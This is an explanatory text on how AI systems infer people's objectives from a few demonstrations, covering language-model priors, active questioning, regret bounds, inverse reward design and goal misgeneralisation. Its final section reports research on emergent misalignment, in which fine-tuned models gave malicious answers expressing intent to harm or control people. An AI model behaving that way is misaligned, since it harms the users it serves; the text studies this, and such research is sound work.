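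In this design the language model suggests candidate programs but doesn't score them. The score combines the planner's likelihood with an optional preference for short programs, and includes no estimate of what people tend to want. Suppose the mug's handle happened to point at the window, as it would in one placement out of eight by chance. A program that required this would have eight times the likelihood of one that didn't. The main safeguard is that a language model is unlikely to suggest such a program.

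Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on simulated tasks in which coloured shapes had to go to particular parts of a table. They compared it with the same kind of language model without the planner's scores, and counted how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner | Without planner |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% |
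| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Tasks with counting or conditions, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate with the planner but barely changed it without the planner. The language model apparently had trouble using the extra evidence without the planner to measure how well each hypothesis explained it.

On a real robot arm, the inferred programs succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the rate after three was 10%. These figures count a program as successful if its planned behaviour was right, and ignore dropped objects. They come from only four tasks, three of which the system interpreted correctly. Surprisingly, the version without the planner did better with less information about the scene. The researchers think its programs had fitted the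 details of the demonstrated scene too closely.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write reward functions as Python code. They score each function by whether it gives high values to situations from expert demonstrations and low values to situations an agent reached by acting at random. They then show the model the situations its best functions scored wrongly, and it revises the code. Finally, they train an agent on the best-scoring function with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

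They tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with keys, balls and doors, using eight demonstrations per task. For comparison, they gave 2,000 demonstrations to GAIL, a neural-network method closely related to adversarial IRL. They also trained an agent on the true reward.

| Task | True reward | Code from 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
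| Pick up an object at a given place | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| All levels with one shared reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The code does well with so few demonstrations, although the comparison with GAIL is somewhat unfair because GAIL's network had to interpret images, while the code could read the type and colour of every object from a table. Sapora and colleagues also supplied useful background knowledge themselves by treating only the final state of each demonstration as a success, since these tasks end when the agent completes them.

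The most informative row is the matching door, one of three levels that the researchers invented so that no language model could have seen them. They report that the learned rewards separated expert from random situations perfectly on held-out data for every BabyAI task, yet the agent trained on this one succeeded less than half as often as the agent with the true reward. The reward code may have given correct values but too little guidance along the way, or it may have rewarded the wrong thing. An agent that moves at random seldom opens any door, so "some door is open" could separate expert from random situations almost as well as "the matching door is open". The full method can remedy this by adding the trained agent's own behaviour to the bad examples and revising the reward again, but the researchers did not use that step on these tasks.

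### Letting the language model set the weights

A language model can also supply P(o). It writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole program. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this product as the prior in ROTE, a method for predicting what a person or machine will do next. In ROTE, a language model takes a short record of behaviour and writes 30 programs that might have produced it. ROTE weights each program by its prior times its likelihood, then predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the programs.

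Each program names one action at every step. The likelihood allows for mistakes by giving that action a probability of 1 − ε and dividing ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. A program that predicts all 20 steps correctly therefore has about 2,000 times the likelihood of one that misses two.

Like a prior based on description length, this one favours short programs, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the objective. Two programs that do the same thing can have different prior probabilities because one has longer comments or less common variable names.

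The weight isn't strictly a prior either, because the language model is given the behaviour before it assigns these probabilities. The system therefore counts the same evidence twice, once when the model writes the program and again in the likelihood, which can make it too confident. This may matter little when predicting the next action from 20 observed steps, but it would matter more for a system that has to judge whether two demonstrations are enough.

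The tests covered scripted agents and people moving around a grid with coloured blocks, and simulated household helpers. One competing method asked a language model directly for the next actions. Another, AutoToM, had a language model suggest goals and beliefs, then used Bayesian inference to find the most likely action. The table gives the best accuracy of each method.

| Whose actions | ROTE | Direct prediction | AutoToM |
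|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People, several steps ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Household helpers, next tool used | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the same behaviour and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between them and ROTE. But ROTE did better on routines, such as going up until blocked and then down, while people did better when somebody was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A program that repeats a routine can predict well without representing any goal, so these results are weaker evidence about inferring objectives than about predicting actions.

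Summarising behaviour in words first did not always help. In the household tests, accuracy fell to 16.0% when the same language model summarised the observations in English before writing code, probably because the summary left out details the program needed. In one grid-world example, the summary described a patrolling agent as exploring at random. A step that improves a system's ideas about puzzles can therefore discard evidence of a person's goal.

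Another option is to learn a prior from goals that people have set themselves. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated room full of toys and furniture, such as throwing balls into a bin, and to say how to score them. The researchers translated each game into a program that awards points based on how someone plays. They then trained a scoring function to distinguish these programs from damaged versions of them, and used it to search for new games. When a new game was of a kind that people had also invented, human judges could not distinguish it from one of theirs. The scoring function also predicted which games people would find more fun and more human-like.

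Such a function could serve as a prior over objectives. A designer can also examine which features raise or lower its score, which is harder with a language model. But Davidson and colleagues used it to generate goals, not to infer them from demonstrations, and its goals were all playroom games, which are a small part of what people want.

### What a score on ARC-AGI-2 shows

ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles that Wang and colleagues used, is now the best-known test of finding a rule from a few examples. In July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. Three years earlier, the loop of proposing and checking hypotheses had solved fewer than a third of the puzzles in the easier version. It is no longer reasonable to say that language models cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

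The result also supports part of the claim that learners and people can share background knowledge. Many rules fit the example grids of any puzzle, so a model that scores above 90% must usually pick the one the puzzle's author intended. Nobody had to hand-write a special language for the puzzles or a ranking of the possible rules.

But these puzzles are a favourable case, because their designers choose examples that teach the rule and make no mistakes in applying it. ARC Prize also checked that people could solve the puzzles, which removes those whose intended rule most people would find strange. A spreadsheet user or a walker in a park hasn't tested their demonstration on anyone, and may want something that few others would guess.

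The score also counts finished grids, so a wrong rule can get credit for producing the right grid, just as "the last number" can produce the right year. The puzzles don't show how strongly someone cares about something either. A person who walks around the lawn is weighing the grass against time, but a grid doesn't have to reveal any such trade-off.

### Common intentions and unusual ones

The main argument for using language models as priors is that they cover many domains. A language written by hand for spreadsheet tasks doesn't apply to kitchen tasks, but the same language model can suggest that a mug belongs on a coaster, that a taxi shouldn't stop in traffic and that "1993" is a year. Without background knowledge of this kind, the results of the experiments with eight demonstrations, or with one to three, would be hard to explain.

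*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, by Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), offers a more direct test, although it concerns how an environment works and not what somebody wants. Their language model uses about ten recorded runs to write a program that predicts the results of actions. Performance got worse as they removed meaningful information about the environment, so the method depended on what the model already knew as well as on the recordings. Replacing only the names of the program's classes with generic ones had no detectable effect. Familiar meaning helps when it points to the right hypothesis, but it can mislead when it is irrelevant to the task, as in the string tasks, where people did better when a cipher hid the words.

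One objection is that nobody can inspect this prior. A designer can read the Python program that a system finally chooses, which is an advantage over a reward hidden in a neural network. But the designer cannot find out why the language model suggested that program rather than another, or list the programs it would never suggest. In Ramachandran and Amir's method, by contrast, somebody who disagrees with the prior can find the formula and change it. Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that they cannot update their system's prior with data because the system relies on an external model. They suggest fine-tuning smaller models instead.

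A second objection is that the prior favours what most people want. This usually helps, but it can fail people with unusual objectives. Suppose a language model gives such an objective a probability of 1% each time it writes a candidate. If it writes 30 candidates independently, there is a 74% chance that none of them is the right one. With a proper prior of 1%, two or three good demonstrations could have made that objective the most probable, but they cannot do so if it is missing from the list of candidates.

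Revising the candidates helps only if the common objectives visibly fail to fit the demonstrations. If a user wants the first four-digit number in a row and the demonstration also fits "the year", the check finds no error and nothing prompts the system to look further. The simulated tasks of Zandonati and colleagues suggest that this problem is real. Some of the tasks were quite arbitrary, such as moving the circles to one corner if there is a triangle and otherwise moving the boxes there. On the hardest group, giving the plain language model ten guesses instead of one helped little, because it rarely produced the right explanation at all. With feedback from the planner, it produced the right explanation much more often, and its ten best guesses included the right program more often than people's single guesses were right.

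*SYNAPSE*, by Modak, Patton and colleagues, learns preferences that differ from person to person, such as whether a taxi should stop near the door or in the shade. Users demonstrate a good stopping place and explain in words why they chose it. A language model turns the explanation into a program with gaps, such as "on the pavement and more than ___ metres from a car". A solver then fills in the numbers that agree with as many demonstrations as possible. If the explanation contains a term the system doesn't know, such as "in the way", the system asks the user what it means.

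They tested whether the program marked the right parts of photographs from an area it had not seen. The score is the overlap between the marked and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover together. For places where a robot could pull over in an emergency, a program learned from 29 demonstrations scored 74.1%. The best alternative, a concept-learning system trained on the full set of labelled images, scored 63.7%. GPT-4 with vision, using only its general knowledge, scored 33.9%, but it had difficulty marking exact regions in an image, regardless of its knowledge of emergencies.

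A better test of the language model's assumptions is to run the system without asking users about their terms, which lowered its score on the whole set of images from 76.1% to 64.1%. Apparently, the language model's general understanding of "far from the car" isn't enough to determine what a particular user means by it.

Ten people also used the system to teach their preferred arrangement of objects on a dinner table. They rated its arrangements 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.2 for LLM-GROP, an earlier method that used a language model for the same task. The gap is less impressive because the users had demonstrated five of the eight arrangements. When they rated arrangements made by one another's programs, each person gave the highest rating to the program learned from their own demonstrations, so a single shared prior would have suited most of them less well. But Modak and colleagues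 collected explanations as well as demonstrations, so their results do not show that a few demonstrations alone can overcome a language model's bias toward what is usual.

The decisive experiment would give a system the same demonstrations from two people, one with a common objective and one with an unusual objective that fits equally well, and then add demonstrations from the second person until the system recognised the unusual objective. None of these studies did that. They measure how often a system is right across a collection of tasks, and a system whose prior always led it to choose the common objective could score well while being wrong every time about people with unusual ones.

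## Acting when several objectives remain plausible

A system whose prior favours the common objective can still serve a person with an unusual one if it doesn't commit to either too early. It can ask the person which objective they intend, or choose an action that does little harm under either. But questions take up time that learning from a few demonstrations should save, and cautious actions give up reward.

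### Questions that separate programs

Users often miss a program's mistakes. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes the Excel author John Walkenbach, who warned that most of the data Flash Fill extracts will be fine, but that people may not notice the exceptions unless they check very carefully. A system that keeps several candidate programs can point the user to the rows where their outputs differ.

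A distinguishing input is one on which two programs that fit all the examples so far give different outputs. *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) uses such inputs to learn short programs without loops. The method finds a program that fits the examples, then looks for a second one that also fits and an input on which the two disagree. Someone supplies the correct output for that input, and this new example rules out at least one of the two programs. The method repeats these steps until all the programs that still fit behave the same as the one it has.

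With the five candidates in the spreadsheet example, the system might ask about "64-67, 1995" to distinguish the first number from the last number, then about "1992 (1-27)" to distinguish the year from the last number. After the two answers, the year is the only candidate left.

"1992 (1-27)" would have been a better first question. At most two of the five candidates would remain after any answer, while "64-67, 1995" can leave three. If all five are equally probable, the answer provides 1.92 bits of information on average for "1992 (1-27)" and 1.37 for "64-67, 1995". *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding the most useful question is hard in general. The paper uses a greedy method, which picks the best next question by an information measure without planning the whole series.

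Reducing 10^100 candidate programs to one would take 333 questions, even if every answer halved the candidates. But a user with one spreadsheet only needs the remaining programs to give the same output for each of its rows. Mayer and colleagues therefore take their questions from the user's file instead of inventing inputs.

Their system, FlashProg, extracts data from documents. It compares its highest-ranked program with ten variants, each with one part replaced, and asks the user about the first place where the results differ. In a bibliography, for example, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. It turns the answer into new examples and learns again. In the user study, no field needed more than five rounds of questions.

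In the study, 29 participants extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. Each person did one task with a basic interface, one with added questions, and one with a tool for browsing English descriptions of the candidate programs. The researchers counted errors at 31 places they had chosen beforehand as needing attention.

| | Questions | Browsing programs |
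|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than the basic interface | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
| Participants who used the feature | 27 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Neither feature significantly changed how long people took. Mayer and colleagues describe both reductions in errors as significant, but the p-value for browsing is above the usual threshold of 0.05. More than 50 other people gave up before finishing, so the ratings come from the more persistent users.

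Participants were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07), but they were no more willing to trust the program on other files. Their caution was justified because the questions had covered only differences that appeared in the current file, and the remaining programs can give different outputs on a new file.

### Asking where a mistake would be costly

In inverse reinforcement learning, the system can choose a situation and ask the person to demonstrate what to do there. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a search through a finite sample of candidate rewards. The system works out the best actions under each candidate, then asks about a situation where it expects the answer to be most informative. Because the demonstrator may make mistakes, an answer lowers the weight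 of the candidates it contradicts without removing them. Melo and Lopes prove that, under suitable conditions, the method converges exponentially fast in the number of answers.

Some disagreements between candidate objectives don't matter, however. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) consider a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. Their robot asks about the situation in which acting on its best guess could fall furthest short of what the person wants.

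To find that situation, the robot draws many reward functions from the posterior and computes the best policy for the most probable one. For each possible starting situation and each sampled function, it then calculates how much reward this policy would lose if that function were the true one. It takes a high percentile of the losses in each situation, such as the 95th, known in finance as the value at risk. It requests a demonstration from the situation where this value is highest, updates the posterior, and repeats the process until the value is below a chosen limit in every situation.

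Suppose the robot has sampled 100 reward functions for two junctions in a park. At the first, 50 favour the left path and 50 the right, but the wrong choice reduces reward by only 0.1. At the second, 90 favour crossing a lawn, but under the other 10, crossing it reduces reward by 5. A robot that asks for help where it is least sure of the right action would ask about the first junction. If it instead asked where the 95th-percentile loss is highest, it would choose the second, since the losses are 0.1 and 5.

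If only four of the 100 functions penalized crossing, the 95th-percentile loss would be zero, however severe the penalty. A designer who worries about rare disasters therefore needs a higher percentile and many more samples.

On simulated grids with 48 features, Brown and colleagues found that this method reduced the loss faster than asking at random or asking where the best action was least certain. They also tested a version in which the robot shows its own behaviour and the person marks the good and bad parts. An earlier method, which searches for the most informative behaviour to show, learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, longer than most people would wait. Theirs took 0.01 seconds.

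### Deciding that the demonstrations are enough

Trinh and colleagues use the same kind of loss estimate to decide when to stop. The loss alone is hard to interpret, because doubling every reward doubles it, so they divide it by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

regret = (V* − V) / (V* − V_random)

V is the value of the robot's policy under the reward function in question, V* is the best possible value, and V_random is the value of acting at random. A regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and a regret of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. In a test with people, the limit was 0.3.

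They also allow for sampling error. If the robot sorts 100 sampled regrets, the 95th could easily fall below the true 95% limit by chance. The 99th has about a 96% chance of exceeding that limit, so it is safer to use.

Whether the demonstrations are enough depends on where the robot will act. In the earlier example, after many detours round the lawn, the posterior approached 0.8 for a walker who wants to spare the grass and 0.2 for one who likes the longer route. In the old park, going round is best under both objectives, so the regret is zero and the robot can stop asking for demonstrations. Once the gardeners have paved the strip across the lawn, the strip is best under the grass objective, but it would give a walker who likes the longer route −9 instead of −6, a loss of 3. A random choice between the two routes would average −7.5, a loss of 1.5, so the regret under this objective is 3/1.5,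 or 2. Since this objective has a probability of 0.2, which is more than 5%, the 95% bound on the regret is also 2, and the robot should ask for a demonstration at the strip.

A simpler rule is to stop when the policy no longer changes. In the old park, that rule would end the questions after a few identical walks, without taking the strip into account. Another is to hold back some demonstrations and check whether the robot's policy agrees with them. Trinh and colleagues compared all three rules with 11 people, who taught a robot in a grid world and a driving simulation and rated the result from 1 to 5.

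| Stopping rule | Grid: situations demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: situations demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Policy matches held-back demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The bound clearly reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few participants. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, which showed randomly chosen situations. The researchers suspect that people chose informative situations, which would fit the experiments on teaching.

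Worst-case guarantees require far more demonstrations. An earlier bound by Abbeel and Ng needs about 1.6 million on the same kind of grid to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. The Bayesian bound needs so few because it assumes that the prior and the noisy-choice rule are correct. It still tolerates some suboptimal demonstrations. In simulation, the robot's rate of wrongly declaring that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

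### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes a robot has to act when nobody is available to answer its questions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot should not maximise the reward function its designer wrote literally, as it normally would, but treat it as evidence of what the designer wants in the setting the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she doesn't think about lava. To interpret what she wrote, the robot assumes

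P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward that a robot following the written function would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Since the training environment contains no lava, the true reward for lava has no effect on V. A function that penalises lava therefore explains what Alice wrote exactly as well as one that ignores it, and the posterior for lava equals the prior.

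Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. The direct path takes four steps, one of them onto lava, and the detour takes eight steps over dirt. Alice's function gives no extra reward or penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally compares −4 with −8 and takes the direct path. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to three values for the unfamiliar terrain, −20, 0 and 20, since a new kind of ground might turn out to be gold.

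| True reward for the new terrain | Direct path | Way round |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 20 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that maximises average reward still walks into the lava. Uncertainty alone doesn't protect it, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around, but gives up 24 points if the terrain is gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. Background knowledge can also help. If the prior average for unfamiliar glowing ground were below −4, even the robot that maximises average reward would go around.

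Cautious planning led the robot into lava less often than the literal reward did on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. This was also true when the designer had no feature for lava and the robot received only 50 sensor readings for each square. Results were worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the robot then had much less information for detecting anything unusual.

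The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but later one identified lava as grass and the other as the target. The written reward relied on one sensor, though a reward using the other would have led to the same training behaviour. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. All the designers in these tests were simulated and made random errors, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real designers tend to make.

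### Looking for what the data leave open

Alice's robot at least had measurements that differed between lava and dirt. In a richer world, almost everything varies in some way that the demonstrations don't cover, and a robot that avoided all of it could hardly move. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks how a highly capable system could find the differences that matter when it learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value.

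He retells a parable about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so the program learned to recognise the weather. It did well on photographs held back from the same two days and badly on new ones. Similarly, if the examples of good outcomes all show happy people, "things that look human and say they are happy" fits the examples as well as "happy people" does. Somebody preparing the examples might never think to include a mechanical figure that imitates happiness and label it worthless.

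Soares proposes that the system identify plausibly relevant dimensions on which the training data provide no information, and ask its operators about them. He presents this as an open problem because the system could ask about wind patterns for a week and elevation for another, and ask whether brains are necessary only after the operators have lost interest. If 20 yes-or-no features never vary in the data, the system could ask about 190 pairs of features and over a million combinations.

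The system therefore needs a prior over questions. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people could work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. A language model could now supply much of that knowledge, but it might put an unusual person's main concern near the bottom of its list of questions.

Another approach is to train several predictors that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced one such method, DivDis, in 2022. It trains a neural network with several outputs, or heads. Every head has to fit the labelled examples, but training also penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions (how much one reveals about another) on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A further term in the training objective keeps a head from giving the same answer to everything. Afterwards, a few new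 labels show which head to use.

In the tank example, suppose the unlabelled photographs include equal numbers of cloudy scenes with tanks, cloudy scenes without tanks, sunny scenes with tanks and sunny scenes without tanks. Two heads that both detect tanks share one bit of information per photograph. A head that detects tanks and one that detects clouds share none, so the penalty favours the second pair. One labelled photograph of a tank in sunshine is then enough to choose between the tank head and the cloud head.

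This requires unlabelled photographs in which tanks and clouds occur separately. The penalty also rewards disagreement regardless of plausibility, so the second head could learn some other difference between the two days, such as the length of the shadows. With only two heads, the method might then never represent the feature the user has in mind.

### When the intended objective is missing

All these methods look for disagreement among the candidates they have. If the learner leaves out the intended objective, the others may agree, and the system becomes confident when it should ask. In the park with the paved strip, if the learner lacks the candidate that rewards the longer route, only "reach the gate" and "reach the gate and spare the grass" remain. The strip is the best route under both, so the bound on regret is zero before the robot has seen any walks. The robot therefore never asks,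 and the walker who likes the view loses 3 points each time.

Programming by example has the same weakness when the language cannot express the intended program. A distinguishing input can reveal this by luck, if the user gives an answer that none of the candidate programs produces. But the system chooses only inputs on which the candidates differ, so it never tests inputs where they all give the same wrong answer.

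A system can use some of its questions to check randomly chosen cases instead. If every candidate is wrong on 5% of rows, checking 59 random rows gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Checking that many rows would be reasonable for a hospital's billing records, but not for a column of 60 references. Random checks also find errors only in the kind of data the user already has.

Language models can write new candidates when an answer is unexpected, instead of relying on a fixed list. *CodeARC* (2025) tests whether they can reproduce 1,114 hidden functions. A model starts with a few inputs and their outputs. It can then try a limited number of other inputs, and submit its program a limited number of times to a tool that looks for differences from the hidden function. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded 52.7% of the time, though newer models may do considerably better.

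This tests how well a model chooses informative inputs, which is only part of finding out what a person wants. The testing tool has access to the right answer, so it can expose an error shared by every program the model has considered. A user has no such tool, and may lose patience or not have decided what they want in that case. SYNAPSE, the system that learned where a taxi should stop, comes closer to the real situation because it asks users about unfamiliar terms. But nothing prompts it to ask when a user gives an unusual meaning to a term it already has a definition for.

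## When the objective is formed by training

A person can read a program or reward function that a system picks from a list, but training a neural network usually produces nothing comparable to read. A network contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes them step by step until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high reward. Each setting of the weights is in effect a candidate, but nobody lists or ranks the candidates. If two settings do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, which one training produces depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights, the algorithm that adjusts them (the optimiser) and what the network learned earlier.

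### A prior that nobody wrote

A calculation with two weights shows how an optimiser can choose. Suppose a network predicts the reward in a video game from two signals, one for a coin and one for the wall at the end of the level. In training the coin always lies beside the wall, and the reward there is 1. The coin gives a signal of 1, while the wall, which fills more of the screen, gives a signal of 3. With weights a and b, the prediction is

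a × 1 + b × 3

Any pair of weights with a + 3b = 1 fits the training data perfectly, including a = 1, b = 0, which responds only to the coin, and a = 0, b = 1/3, which responds only to the wall. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The wall's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, so each step changes b three times as much as a. Starting from zero, the weights end at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The network then predicts 0.1 for a coin in the open and 0.9 for a wall with no coin.

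Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares, so a Gaussian prior centred on zero would also have favoured it. Here the prior comes from the optimiser and the starting point rather than from a designer, and small changes to either can reverse it. If earlier training had left the weights at 1 and 0, the error would have been zero from the first step, and the network would have kept responding only to the coin. If the artist had drawn the coin larger, so that its signal was also 3, the coin and the wall would have contributed equally to the prediction. For this network, simplicity depends on how strongly a feature shows up in the input, which has little to do with what anyone wants.

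Nobody can work out the preferences of a large network this way, but researchers know something about their general direction. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than produce any particular complicated one, so training tends to find simple functions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to objectives in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They expect a trained agent to learn a proxy, an objective that correlates with the intended one in training, when the proxy uses simpler features or offers more frequent rewards. They give the example of evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who want food and love.

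One of their experiments shows such a preference. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the training data did not favour either. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would have needed to know beforehand that colour was easier than shape for this network.

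### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. A computer generates varied levels, so an agent that memorised a few sequences of moves would fail. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

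The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an objective that matched the intended one only in training. The reward function contained no mistake, since the agent had been rewarded only for touching a coin.

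When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. The two-weight network illustrates why so few exceptions might matter. If 2% of its examples show a coin without a wall and still give a reward of 1, the only weights that fit every example are a = 1 and b = 0. But gradient descent corrects the remaining error over 500 times more slowly than it learned the original prediction, so a short training run could end before the exceptions had much effect.

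In a less encouraging experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. They enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although by then the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact location.

Even the CoinRun agent was not completely indifferent to coins. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run past it, and their agent did so slightly less often. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and doubts that such a small advantage means much, because the agent may just have become better at not dying or getting stuck. It also reports that a second agent, which kept learning in the changed levels without rewards, did go for the coin. Like DivDis,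 this method relies on unlabelled experience of levels where the coin is not at the end.

These agents were small networks that learned from screen images alone, and the experiments were done before most agents started from a language model, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would make the same mistake. The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced it in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, using only ten examples in a prompt. In each example, the model evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. When the researchers then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The prompt had instructed it to give the answer once it knew all the values, but every example had begun with a question.

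In another test by Shah and colleagues, the data did contain enough information to tell the objectives apart. An agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields as protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, although it had never been rewarded for collecting a shield. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

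### A narrow lesson that spreads

A language model has usually been through several kinds of training before a designer shows it any demonstrations. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

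In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. They counted how many answers to 44 unrelated prompts showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

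They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad answers. A reward is one number per answer and carries much less information than a written example, but it was enough to cause broad misalignment in many domains. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues describe work by Edward Turner and co-authors, who found the effect in smaller models, including models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. One of their models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

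Harmless training examples can also lead to misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced some misaligned answers, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. Betley and colleagues have since used the name "weird generalization" for the wider pattern, in which training on a narrow behaviour causes broader changes of a different kind.

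The rates are difficult to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates depend on the questions, the grading model and the thresholds, and that some tests do not distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. In their own tests of eight models and 13 data sets, models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

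### Why training prefers the broad change

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn "give bad advice about medicine" or "give bad advice", since both fit the examples. As in the two-weight calculation, gradient descent will mostly make the general change if that change needs smaller adjustments. Anna Soligo, Turner and their co-authors argued in 2026 that it does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise this result by saying that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

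Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a solution that did less damage elsewhere. No run was clearly better aligned than another while fitting the training data at least as well. This is evidence that the preference does not depend on one particular schedule, though they tried only a few kinds on a single data set.

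Nadaf tested where the general solution comes from. He gave a model identical text, introduced once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model already had a common way of representing reckless speakers before any harmful fine-tuning. When he blocked these directions in the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

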